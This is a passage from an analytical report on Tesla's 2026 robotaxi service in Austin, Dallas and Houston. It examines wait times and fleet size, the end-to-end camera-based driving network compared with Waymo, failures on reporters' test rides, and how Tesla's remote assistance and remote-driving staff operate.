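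Manhattan had about 50 Uber drivers per square kilometer on average. Fifty Teslas in 245 square miles is about one per 13 square kilometers, more than 600 times as sparse. If Uber could enter this state with that many drivers, Tesla's service in Austin was certainly at risk of it.

It is less clear whether Austin's fleet was on a wild goose chase. If all 50 Teslas had been working in April with only three or four idle, the equation would put about 18 of them on the way to riders, far past the warning sign. But Tesla's mileage makes it doubtful that its cars were so busy. Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles for late January to 22 July. If about 25 cars drove them, a rough guess from the published counts, each averaged some 80 miles a day, or four hours at 20 miles an hour. A fleet on a wild goose chase would have driven much more. It seems more likely that many of the cars were off the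 road for much of the day, leaving riders with a smaller fleet than the counts suggest.

Uber's drivers earn less when they spend their time on long pickups, and some go home, which deepens the shortage. Tesla avoids this problem because its cars have no drivers, but it can't bring extra cars onto the road for an evening by paying more, as Uber can.

### Prices, refusals and what the formula leaves out

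Castillo and colleagues recommend higher prices at busy times as the best way out of a wild goose chase. In their model of Manhattan, a price 30% below the best one reduced the total benefit to riders, drivers and the company by 41%, while a price 30% above it reduced that benefit by less than 4%. Their coauthor Knoepfle worked for Uber, which is known for this kind of pricing, so readers may want to discount the recommendation somewhat. It is still plausible that underpricing does more harm than overpricing, since this follows from the same equation.

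Tesla set its fares low instead. *Tesla's robotaxis are cheaper than Waymo, but the wait times are longer*, an article from the technology site The Verge, describes them as "dirt-cheap" and draws on data from the price-comparison app Obi. In San Francisco between November 2025 and January 2026, the average estimated wait for a Tesla was 15.32 minutes, longer than for Waymo, Uber or Lyft. Tesla's cars there have human drivers, so long waits can occur without driverless software. The data can't separate the effect of low fares from the effect of having few cars.

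The other remedies in the 2017 paper are to ration rides when demand is high, or to refuse to send a car from beyond a certain distance. The published version, Castillo and colleagues' *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), confirms that some changes to how cars and riders are matched can prevent the problem. Tesla's app seems to have done something similar. The Bloomberg reporter in Austin got a "high service demand" message that blocked bookings, and in Dallas the Reuters reporter also saw one that read "no rides available nearby".

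If the app worked that way in Austin in April, some of the 27% of checks that found no car may have come when cars were idle but too far away. Refusing such requests would spare the fleet long pickups and make the published waits look shorter, because the longest waits would be left out. It also makes the service unreliable, which is Castillo and colleagues' main objection to rationing.

The square root law depends on random scatter, but real requests cluster downtown, around the university and at the end of concerts. A car that has just dropped someone off in a busy district is already close to the next rider, so waits should be shorter there than the formula gives, and longer in outer suburbs. Riders near the edge of the service area are also worse off, because cars can reach them from only one side.

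Tesla can do better than random placement by moving idle cars to where it expects requests. If ten cars were spaced evenly over 245 square miles, the nearest would be about 1.9 miles from the average rider in a straight line, compared with 2.5 miles if they were placed at random. That would cut the pickup time by roughly a quarter. Kleywegt and Shao found in simulations that a ride-hailing company made very low profits when it relied on prices alone and didn't reposition its cars. Repositioning takes up some of an empty car's time, but the company can still dispatch the car while it is on its way to a new spot.

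June's fleet was so small that, even with ten idle cars perfectly spaced, the average rider would have been about seven minutes from the nearest one at 20 miles an hour.

### Waits after the fleet grew

There is much less evidence on waits for the months when Tesla added most of its cars. In early September, when the Cybercab entered service, Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 200 Teslas without safety drivers in six cities (Fortune, 2026). The best account of waits at that time comes from a Tesla enthusiast who posts as Whole Mars Catalog.

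Basenor's *Cybercab Wait Times and UX* (2026) reports that on 7 September this rider found that waits for a Cybercab exceeded a seven-minute target. Tesla also holds a car at the pickup point for seven minutes, so Basenor may have mixed up the two. In a clearer post on 14 September, the rider wrote that waits were "not too bad" after the launch-week rush, but that Tesla "still needs more cars to consistently hit 5–10 minute wait times".

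That is one fan's impression, but fans have little reason to invent a shortage. A rider who hopes for a pickup in five to ten minutes is also in a different position from one who finds no car on a quarter of attempts. Under the square root law, an average pickup time of ten minutes would require about ten idle cars in the 272 square miles that Tesla covered before its November expansion, and an average of five minutes would require nearly 40.

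Once the service had two kinds of car, riders could not choose a Cybercab, and the car they got depended on their group size and on what was available, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026). Since the Cybercab has two seats, three people traveling together have to wait for a Model Y, even if Cybercabs are idle nearby. Cybercab rides in Austin also stopped at 10 p.m. in September, according to Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab vs. Waymo in Austin* (2026), so the new cars did not at first help riders going home late.

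Tesla's fleet has since grown much faster than its service area, but it is unclear how many of the roughly 1,300 cars listed on Robotaxi Tracker in early December operate in Austin. If 500 do, and one in five is idle at a given moment, there would be 100 idle cars across 689 square miles. The nearest would be about five minutes from the average rider, under the same assumptions about streets and speed as before.

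The mileage also suggests that the cars have time to spare. Each car drives about 1,240 miles a week, or about nine hours a day at 20 miles an hour. There could still be a shortage on a Friday evening, and the average doesn't show where the idle cars are. If most of them wait for requests in central Austin, a rider in one of the northern suburbs that Tesla added in December could still have a long wait.

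## How the car drives and where rides go wrong

Riders also had trouble after the car arrived. In 2026, reporters and customers described Teslas that took long detours, stopped far from the destination or did not set off. These failures come from different parts of the system, and some have little to do with how well the software steers.

### From cameras to steering

A Tesla robotaxi films the road with eight cameras. It has no radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains in comparing the Cybercab with a Waymo.

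The video goes to a Tesla-designed computer in the car. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk at a computer vision workshop in Denver, Elluswamy (2026) said every car has two of the company's AI4 chips, with duplicate power supplies and camera feeds. Each chip runs a copy of the driving software and checks the other's results. If one fails, the other can drive the car. While both work, Tesla uses them together to run more capable software, so a car that loses a chip presumably continues with less computing power.

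The driving software is one large neural network, a program that gets its behavior from training rather than from rules that engineers write. The network takes in video, sound, the car's speed and motion, a map and the planned route. It produces two numbers, one for how far to turn the wheel next and one for how hard to accelerate or brake.

Elluswamy estimated the size of this task in an October 2025 post, which appears in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Suppose the network divides each image into patches of 5 by 5 pixels and uses the last 30 seconds of video:

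7 cameras × 36 frames a second × 5 million pixels × 30 seconds ÷ 25 pixels per patch ≈ 1.5 billion patches

Elluswamy puts the total, including the other inputs, at about two billion. Most of it comes from the cameras, since half a minute of sound at 48,000 samples a second adds only 1.4 million. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much the network has to ignore. For example, it must not learn to brake because tree branches are moving.

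Engineers call this design "end-to-end". Tesla previously used a modular system, in which one program found objects, another predicted where they would go and a third planned a path. A modular system is easier to debug, but Elluswamy (2025) argued in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that it loses information each time one program passes its results to the next.

Elluswamy also argued that some decisions are too hard to write as rules. In one clip, a Tesla comes to a large puddle on a two-way road and goes around it using the oncoming lane, as a person would if they could see that the road was clear. A rule against entering that lane would have sent the car through the water. A programmer would have to specify how much water justifies how much risk, but a network can learn the balance from examples of human driving.

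A single network also responds in a predictable time, which is useful because a car going 40 miles an hour moves about 20 inches between camera frames.

Separate navigation software chooses the roads, and the network follows the route while dealing with traffic. Elluswamy spent little time on navigation in either talk, although many complaints about rides seem to stem from it.

### How Tesla trains and tests the network

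Tesla trains the network on recordings of people driving. The network learns to produce the steering and speed that the driver chose from what the cameras recorded. According to wallstreetcn, Tesla's cars supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours.

Most of that driving is uneventful, and Tesla could not store it all, so it looks for unusual moments. For example, a small network in the car can detect a particular kind of scene, or Tesla can compare what the driving network predicted with what happened.

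To show what this can achieve, Elluswamy used a clip in which a car spins out ahead of a Tesla, hits a barrier and bounces back. The Tesla starts braking hard before the other car reaches the barrier, while that car is still moving out of its path, and slows by about nine miles an hour every second. In a clip from the 2026 talk, an empty robotaxi swerves around cyclists who fall in front of it. Tesla chose these clips, so they can't show how often the software gets such cases wrong.

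A network may predict drivers' choices well on recordings, where its mistakes have no consequences, and still drive badly. On the road, a car that drifts a few inches gets a slightly different view, and its next mistake adds to the last one.

Tesla therefore tests new versions in a simulator, which is also a neural network. It generates what all eight cameras would record next, given past video and a driving action. Engineers can replay an old failure, such as a Tesla coming too close to someone walking a dog at night, and check whether the new version keeps its distance. They can also change the scene so that a neighboring car cuts in.

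Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest problem in self-driving, because a car can drive safely for a year and then have one failure that stops the program. A large end-to-end network is supposed to help by learning from all the rare cases at once, so that fixing one does not break another. However, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* describes FSD updates as often bringing progress with some regression.

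### What is known about the robotaxi version

Shortly before the service opened in June 2025, Musk said that the robotaxis were unmodified Model Ys running a new version of the software. He said this version would "merge to main branch soon", meaning that Tesla planned to combine it with the version customers had. Electrek's *Tesla driverless robotaxi spotted in Austin for the first time* reported that the robotaxi software had about four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the customers' version. But in the post the article quotes, Musk attributed the larger number to a more advanced model that was still in early testing.

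In November 2025 Casey Blaine, Tesla's senior regulatory counsel, emailed the California Public Utilities Commission about the company's Bay Area cars, which have human drivers. Blaine wrote that, unlike the software in Texas, the software in these cars was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver", according to Insurance Journal.

That seems to conflict with Elluswamy's remark that the difference between the supervised and unsupervised modes is mainly legal. The two descriptions could both be accurate if the versions share most of their network but respond differently when something goes wrong. A customer's car can return control to its driver, but a robotaxi with nobody in the front seat has to stop somewhere sensible or get help from remote staff. The robotaxi also needs rules about where it may drive and stop, which the driver can decide in a customer's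 car.

It is unclear how much Tesla also tunes the network itself for the robotaxi cities. Electrek reported in 2025 that the company was optimizing the software for a limited part of Austin. If Tesla still does this for each city it enters, expansion will be slower and more expensive than Musk suggests when he describes the technology as one that "works anywhere."

### Lidar, radar and detailed maps

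Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures the shape of the surroundings to within millimeters, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

The cars also carry high-definition maps, which Waymo prepares before opening in a city and then keeps up to date. The software uses the map as one more source of information. Because the map already records the road's permanent features, the software can devote more computing power to whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

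Waymo uses large neural networks too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one part fuses the sensor data for quick reactions. Another part, built with Google's Gemini model, works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane is clear. A third network predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

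During training, corrections flow through this whole system, much as they do in Tesla's. But Waymo also has the system produce an explicit list of objects and road features, and a separate onboard program checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The program can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Tesla's two chips also check each other, but they run copies of the same network, so this guards mainly against hardware failure. If one copy misreads a sign, the other probably will too. Elluswamy responds to the charge that end-to-end systems are black boxes by saying that Tesla's network can produce other outputs, including a 3D model of the scene and plain-language explanations. Engineers can use these to find out why a car made a mistake. As Elluswamy describes them, they are mostly development tools, while Waymo's check works during the ride.

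Tesla's case for leaving out the extra equipment is partly about cost. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla already installs them and the computer in the cars it sells. Electrek, which often criticizes Tesla, accepts that Tesla's hardware is much cheaper than Waymo's.

Tesla also argues that its approach is more general. Elluswamy showed customers' cars in China coping with dense fog and backing up a mountain road to let another car pass, and said that Tesla had used no Chinese data to train the first version it released there. Expanding costs more for a company that has to map every city and fit expensive sensors to every car than for one that only has to send out software.

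The robotaxi service only partly supports this argument. The San Antonio service started with a large area, which would have been hard to arrange if each neighborhood needed months of preparation. But its robotaxis drive only within mapped zones, and the app blocks some trips within them. The customers' cars in Elluswamy's clips had a person at the wheel, except when using Smart Summon, a parking feature.

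### Waymo's "false summit" argument

Waymo argues that a company can't reach safe driverless service by gradually improving a driver-assistance system. It calls this approach a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches it and sees the real peak farther on. Waymo did not mention Tesla, but the description fits Tesla's strategy.

The argument is that human drivers correct small problems without thinking, so the recordings never show what the software would have done next. Billions of supervised miles can therefore leave gaps that appear only when the car drives unsupervised. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, adds that AI models still make things up and that a car can't try again when they do. He told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found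 that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

Axios points out that Waymo has an interest in this conclusion. Standards that reward years of driverless testing would favor the company that has done the most of it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, even with detailed maps and extra sensors, Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to more than a dozen American cities.

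Tesla has also gone further than the metaphor suggests. It started with driver assistance, and by December 2026 it was running well over a thousand cars, most or all without an employee inside. But carrying passengers does not by itself refute Waymo's claim, which is about safety at scale.

The failures that riders reported in the spring and summer give the argument some support. A customer who uses FSD decides where to get out, takes over when the car hesitates, and ignores the navigation when it gives a bad route. Tesla's recordings contain plenty of human driving but much less about how a car should handle those situations alone. Its driverless miles are now beginning to provide that data.

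### Ten rides in Austin

A Bloomberg reporter took ten rides with the service in Austin in the weeks before their article appeared in June 2026. Three of the cars had a human monitor in the front seat. That was a big change from January, when the Tesla enthusiast David Moss needed 58 robotaxis to get one without a monitor.

One car arrived at a Tesla showroom with nobody inside and then did not start the trip. Its screen showed red bars and a message to contact support. The remote assistant could not fix the problem and suggested booking another car, which was 13 minutes away.

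The most likely cause is a fault in the car or its computer that the software detected before setting off. A car with two chips that check each other might well not start the trip if one had failed, but a bad camera or door sensor could have the same effect. Whatever the fault, not driving was probably the right response, but the service should not have sent that car to a passenger.

Several other rides began or ended in the wrong place. Cars stopped across the street or several buildings away, even when there was parking in front. On a trip to a coffee shop, the car dropped the reporter off in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck. When the reporter booked a ride from the coffee shop a little later, the same car parked out of sight on another street.

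The car had driven to both places without apparent difficulty, so the problem was probably how Tesla's software chooses a stopping point. An address on an ordinary map is a single point, and the nearest piece of road may be an alley behind the building, whereas people look for the entrance. The car chose two different bad stopping points for the same shop, which suggests that Tesla either had no fixed stopping place on record for it or used different rules for pickups and drop-offs.

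In April, another Austin rider posted that a robotaxi had stopped a quarter of a mile from the destination even though a monitor was on board. While walking the rest of the way, the rider saw a Waymo drop off a passenger at the right spot.

Some passengers were much happier. Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest has long backed Tesla, called a recent ride "remarkable", although Tesla got a $75 ticket for it.

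### Dallas and Houston

Reuters published a report on its test rides in Dallas and Houston in May 2026, less than a month after Tesla launched its service there. At 4:55 on a Monday afternoon, a reporter tried to book a Tesla from Southern Methodist University to Dallas City Hall, about five miles south. Uber offered a car in eight minutes and a 22-minute ride.

The Tesla app had no car available for 36 minutes, then found one 19 minutes away. The ride took nearly 35 minutes because the car stayed off the expressway to downtown, and it ended at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. The waits, ride and walk add up to an hour and three-quarters, more than half of it spent waiting, so the shortage of cars delayed this trip more than the driving software did.

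When the reporter pressed the support button, an agent said the area around City Hall was "restricted", although it was inside Tesla's published service area. "We're still in the beta version," the agent added. Tesla had evidently barred its cars from stopping there, so the drop-off location was the result of a company rule, not a mistake by the car.

The same restriction probably explains why the reporter's other downtown trips also ended about 15 minutes' walk from the destination. On a trip to a farmers' market, the car stopped on the far side of a freeway, and the suggested walking route went under overpasses strewn with trash and smelling of urine. The software may have picked the nearest permitted point on the map without accounting for conditions along the walk.

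On another Dallas ride, the car missed the same left turn four times. The turn was opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. Each time, the car went straight and circled back with a series of right turns. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and soon afterward the car made the turn. Reuters does not say whether the attendant intervened.

This is the clearest failure of the driving network in any of these tests. The network probably misread the signs as applying to the street it was supposed to enter. That mistake would have delayed the ride by only a minute or two if the navigation had then chosen another route. Instead, the navigation seems to have kept choosing the shortest route, which led back to the turn the network would not make.

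A detailed map would probably have helped here, since it can record where each lane leads and which signs belong to the off-ramp. Lidar would have made little difference. None of the Bloomberg or Reuters rides went wrong because the cameras had obviously missed an object, so these tests are better evidence about maps and route planning than about cameras.

In Houston, another Reuters reporter got one ride on a weeknight. When she tried to book a second, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and later canceled the trip. The app found no cars for the next half hour, and she took an Uber. Tesla seems to have had very few cars on the road there that evening, since the same car came up twice.

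### The 70-minute detour and the highways

The longest detour on record happened in Austin in September 2026, soon after the Cybercab entered service. A rider booked a trip from 99 Ranch Market to the Domain, a shopping district. Both are in north Austin, about ten minutes apart by highway. The Cybercab drove far south and through East Austin, and the trip took 70 minutes.

Lambert reports that other riders worked out an explanation, which the passenger accepted. Tesla's robotaxis did not use highways such as MoPac and US-183, and riders said the cars also avoided street-level railroad crossings. The car therefore had to follow a commuter rail line south until it reached a bridge over the tracks.

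If that explanation is right, the driving network made no error. The navigation found a route that obeyed both restrictions, and nothing in the system rejected it for taking seven times as long as usual. The passenger had no warning, because the app showed an estimated price before the ride but not an estimated duration. The fare was $20, roughly the market rate. The passenger titled the post "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour", but this was a joke, since a rider can end a trip at any time.

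Tesla's software can drive on highways, and customers use FSD there. In an October 2025 talk, Elluswamy said a new Tesla had driven itself that year from the Austin factory to a buyer's home on a route that included a highway. He also described the Austin robotaxis as driving below 40 miles an hour with an empty seat. The transcript has "passenger seat", almost certainly a slip for "driver's seat", since monitors were still riding in the front passenger seat.

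Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* argues that Tesla avoided highways because its cameras-only system was less confident at high speed. The consequences of a mistake probably matter as much as the software's confidence. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a side street can stop and wait for help, but if it stops in the middle lane of a highway, the car behind may hit it.

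In June, Teslarati listed Interstate 35 among the places newly open to the service. Given the riders' experience in September, this probably meant that the zone now included streets on both sides of the highway. A photograph in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) shows a Cybercab on Interstate 280 in California on 19 September, so Tesla had Cybercabs on highways by then, though not with paying passengers in Austin. It is unclear whether Tesla has since opened Austin's highways to paying passengers. If it hasn't, the northern suburbs that joined the service area in December are still a slow ride from downtown.

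### "Paranoid" cars or unfinished software

Musk offered an explanation for many of these problems on Tesla's April call with investors. He said wider deployment was waiting on "convenience issues". The car is "programmed for maximum safety", he said, so it sometimes "gets paranoid and gets stuck". For example, it might be "scared to cross railroads", not know what to do at a broken traffic light, or drive in circles when construction blocks the road.

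Excessive caution would explain several of the rides. The September detour may have happened because Tesla routed its cars around railroad crossings, where they were too cautious. The four missed turns in Dallas resemble the endless loop Musk described, except that a sign, rather than construction, seems to have caused them. Caution does not explain why a car would stop in an alley or arrive for a pickup and be unable to leave.

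Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles and teaches law at the University of South Carolina, thought the same symptoms probably meant the technology was not ready. He told Bloomberg that Tesla, a confident company with a supremely confident leader, was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". He saw the small fleet in Texas as mostly a publicity move or a showcase for investors.

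Musk and Smith disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Any driving system needs a confidence threshold for proceeding. If Tesla sets it high, the cars will stop for harmless things, and if Tesla lowers it, they will sometimes proceed when they should have stopped. Only better software can reduce both kinds of mistake. Smith's point is roughly that a car isn't yet ready to replace a taxi if it is safe only when it is too cautious to cross a railroad.

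Musk nearly conceded this on the same call, saying that the limit on expansion was "rigorous validation, making sure things are completely safe", and that Tesla did not want a single accidental injury. Electrek points out that the inconvenience therefore results from unfinished safety work.

"Maximum safety" also overstates how cautiously the cars drove. William White, the Austin police lieutenant responsible for autonomous-vehicle safety, told Reuters that on test rides in 2025 the cars consistently went five miles an hour over the speed limit. Tesla replied that keeping up with traffic was safer. That may be true, but it means the company was balancing caution against convenience, as human drivers do.

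Smith's judgment was reasonable in June, when Tesla had just 59 robotaxis in all of Texas. It needs some revision now that the company has registered about 30 times as many, because a fleet of that size is more than a showcase, even if it still has faults.

### Whether version 15 came before the growth

In June Musk wanted to wait for version 15 of FSD before adding many more cars. He described it as a complete overhaul of the software's architecture, with ten times as many parameters as the previous version. The robotaxis had trouble in rare situations. A larger network can learn more from examples of these in its training data, but it also needs more computing power.

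Version 15 began to reach customers in North America on 21 November 2026, according to *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By then Tesla had already registered about four-fifths of the robotaxis it had in Texas at the end of that month. Going by the customer release date, Tesla did not wait for version 15 before registering most of its Texas fleet.

But the robotaxis got the new software earlier. The Cybercabs that entered service in September ran an unsupervised form of version 15 on a modified AI4 computer that Tesla does not offer in customers' cars. Musk also said that version 15 consisted of seven core technologies and that the robotaxi fleet was already using 40% of them.

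Most of the cars Tesla registered over the summer were Model Ys, which probably had only parts of version 15, while most of those it added from September to November were Cybercabs. So Musk's condition held for most of the growth but not for the summer's increase. Software may not have been the only constraint. Tesla began regular production of the Cybercab in April, so it could not have registered hundreds in the spring even with perfect software.

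The new version did not fix every problem. The 70-minute detour happened in a Cybercab, which should have been running version 15 by then. A better driving network can't shorten a trip if the navigation is still set to avoid highways and railroad crossings.

凤凰网 also reports Tesla's claim that version 15 is 25 times as good as its predecessor at handling key safety scenarios. That figure depends on which scenarios Tesla chose and how it scored them. Version 15 also handles road signs better, which might help at intersections like the one in Dallas.

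Cars were still getting stuck in December. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Musk said at the shareholder meeting on 3 December that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely. He also said the software to let a Cybercab's owner do the same was not finished.

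## The people behind the driverless cars

When a Tesla with empty front seats gets stuck, someone outside the car has to resolve the problem. Several kinds of staff look after the cars and their riders, some with much more control than others.

| Role | Where they work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | Front seat of the robotaxi | Stop the car or take over |
| Staff in a following car | A second vehicle close behind | Watch, and reach the car quickly |
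| Remote assistance | Tesla offices in Austin and Palo Alto | Advise the software, change the route, talk to the rider |
| Remote driving | The same offices | Drive the car directly at up to 10 miles an hour |
| Rider support | Outside the car | Answer questions, suggest another car |
| Cleaning, charging and repair crews | Depots and service centers | Prepare the car between rides |

A monitor in the passenger seat has no pedals, but The Verge's *Tesla robotaxis spotted on public roads without safety monitors* mentions a kill switch for emergencies. *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?*, a post on Brad Templeton's self-driving car blog, Brad Ideas, compares this monitor to a driving instructor who has a brake and can grab the wheel. One monitor intervened at a railroad crossing in the first month, according to Fortune.

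It is less clear what staff in the cars that follow the robotaxis can do. When a test car appeared in Austin in June 2025 with another Tesla behind it, Electrek guessed that someone in the second car could take control of the first or stop it. A command sent from that close would arrive with very little delay.

Tesla's remote operators also talk to passengers, so remote assistance overlaps with rider support. It is unclear whether a separate team handles routine questions, such as those about fares.

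### When the monitors left

After the first public rides in January 2026, the number of cars without monitors peaked at eight that winter, and at least four of the eight then went 30 days without anyone logging them, Jalopnik reported in *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

A change in the version of FSD that customers use may have made Tesla willing to start. Some errors used to make FSD return control to the driver immediately, but a version from that winter kept trying to recover by itself, as a driverless car must be able to do. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, thought this was probably why Tesla had become more confident, but expected cars to keep following the robotaxis for as long as the software needed human help.

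In spring, most of the robotaxis still carried monitors, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. Three days after the 3 June announcement, the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision* reported that three of the 25 cars then on Robotaxi Tracker still had monitors. Bloomberg's reporter had a monitor on three of ten rides around that time.

Sources disagree about when Tesla removed the monitors. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* reported on the service's anniversary in June that Tesla had removed them "entirely earlier this year", and Sawyer Merritt posted much the same on 22 June. But around 20 August McKanna, who runs the tracker, described the change as only "a couple weeks" old. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that all 170 Austin rides logged over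 those two weeks, in 54 cars, had no monitor. The tracker had previously listed some of those cars' license plates as supervised.

The August evidence is much stronger. If 12% of the cars had still carried monitors, as in early June, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 54 would be about one in a thousand. The tracker's crowdsourced sample wasn't random, and McKanna had worked at Tesla that summer, but riders on Reddit and X also reported finding no monitors.

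Austin's fleet therefore almost certainly had no monitors by the first half of August. Merritt's date could still be right, because some of the tracker's data had been out of date. Tesla North's "earlier this year" can't refer to a time much before June, because reporters were still meeting monitors that month.

San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on Austin's streets in September. A monitor in one of these cars could do little more than a passenger. Staff who reach a stuck Cybercab can't simply get in and drive it away, so remote control matters more for these cars than for the Model Ys.

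### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff could only give advice and had no way to drive a truck remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely. Karen Steakley, a director of public policy at Tesla, signed the company's reply on 26 March, and Markey's office published it in the same file as Aurora's.

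Steakley's letter describes roughly this procedure:

1. The car's software or a rider asks for help, and the request joins a queue.
2. Tesla's internal software assigns an operator, who can't connect to cars at will. The operator logs in with a physical security device and receives video, sound and data from the car.
3. If the rider asked for help, the operator talks to them over an audio link. If the car asked, the operator can advise the software, change the car's path or destination, restart its systems, lock or unlock the doors, or nudge it a short distance forward or back.
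4. If nothing else works, the operator can ask to drive. The car must be moving at no more than two miles an hour, and its software must grant the request. The operator can then drive at up to 10 miles an hour.

Tesla's system checks the connection and the car's condition before the car accepts direct control. Steakley called remote driving a "last resort" for rare cases, such as when a car in a bad spot would otherwise have to wait for Tesla staff or emergency services. Remote staff have had two low-speed crashes while driving robotaxis.

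Some press reports suggest that people drive the cars remotely much more than this. The Miami Herald article states that people remotely drove "many" of the 25 tracked cars, and Bonk wrote that some rides that seemed unsupervised had been connected to remote drivers. Neither gives evidence that remote driving was normal. If Tesla's limits are as Steakley described, it can't have been, because a five-mile trip at 10 miles an hour would take at least half an hour.

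### Why remote driving is slow

Video takes time to reach the operator, and the operator's command takes time to travel back. Meanwhile the car keeps moving:

distance traveled = speed × delay

During a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travels 4.4 feet at 10 miles an hour and 17.6 feet at 40 miles an hour. If the operator also takes one second to react, the car travels a total of 19 feet at 10 miles an hour and 76 feet at 40 miles an hour before it starts to brake.

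*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites 2019 research that found a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave the senator neither an average nor a worst-case delay. Other companies mostly reported average one-way delays between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a worst case of half a second.

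Delay matters less for remote advice than for remote driving, because the car's software still does the driving and the car can wait if the answer comes late. A remotely driven car also needs to stop safely by itself if the connection fails, which is much easier at walking pace than in fast traffic.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo told Markey that it does not use remote drivers. Its cars send requests for help in ambiguous situations, even when they could proceed on their own, and usually resolve the problem before an agent responds. The software can reject an agent's advice. Agents can control a car remotely only to get it off a fast road after it has stopped, by moving it onto the shoulder at two miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had done this outside training.

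Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half of its agents worked in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay was 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for those in the United States. Tesla's remote operators all work in the United States and must have held an American driver's license for at least three years.

Human error is still a risk when staff can only advise the cars. Markey's office cites a federal investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information, even though the car could reject bad advice.

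A small staff can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars requested confirmation before crossing intersections with dark traffic lights. The requests overwhelmed the agents, and cars stopped in the road. Tesla told California regulators that its own cars there had finished every ride that day, but Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* points out that those cars had human drivers.

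None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often remote staff intervene, so it is hard to compare how well their cars drive without help. Waymo's agents have less control over the cars than Tesla's do, but they may have to help more or less often.

### Did each car have its own watcher?

One possible explanation for the tiny fleet in June is that Tesla had a person watching each car remotely, and so could add cars only as fast as it added staff.

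Tesla probably watched its first empty cars this closely. Templeton strongly suspects that every self-driving company has done this with a kill switch at hand, and thinks it would be foolish not to. A photograph of Tesla's control room from June 2025 shows consoles with steering wheels. The Miami Herald reported that Tesla also had people monitoring the cars remotely at the launch, when every car still had a human monitor inside.

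Steakley's account of a help queue suggests that by March 2026 the remote operators were no longer watching one car each. But the account describes only the staff who answer requests for help, so a separate team could have watched the video from every car. Tesla has not disclosed how many cars each remote worker covers.

Even if every car had its own watcher, a shortage of watchers probably didn't keep the fleet at about 20. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours of each shift at their desks and work at most five days in a row. Covering one car for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, would take about three full-time people, so 20 cars would need about 60. Tesla has more than 100,000 employees, and before the 2025 launch it had already doubled the staff who label driving video in Utah to about 300. It could have found 60 watchers, or 300, if it had trusted the software enough to add the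 cars. Assigning a watcher to each car would have reflected Tesla's caution more than it separately limited the fleet.

The growth since then makes one watcher per car very unlikely today. Mileage is a better test of this than the number of registered cars, because many of those may be parked, and a parked car needs no watcher. In early December, Tesla's cars were driving 230,400 miles a day, which takes about 11,500 hours at 20 miles an hour. Watching all those hours would require some 2,150 full-time staff, compared with about 750 in mid-October, so Tesla would have had to hire and train 1,400 people in six or seven weeks.

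Having one remote watcher per car would also have made little financial sense. Uber and Lyft drivers earned about $23 an hour in 2025, according to Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025). At the same pay, a watcher would cost Tesla $1.15 per mile driven, and the company would still be paying one worker for each car.

If Tesla staffed its remote assistance as thinly as Waymo does, 1,300 cars would need about 30 people on duty at a time, which would take around 135 employees to cover every hour of the week. Tesla's number is probably higher, because its service is newer and its staff do more. Tesla may also still watch some cars full time, for example in a new city.

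### Trips and pay for human drivers

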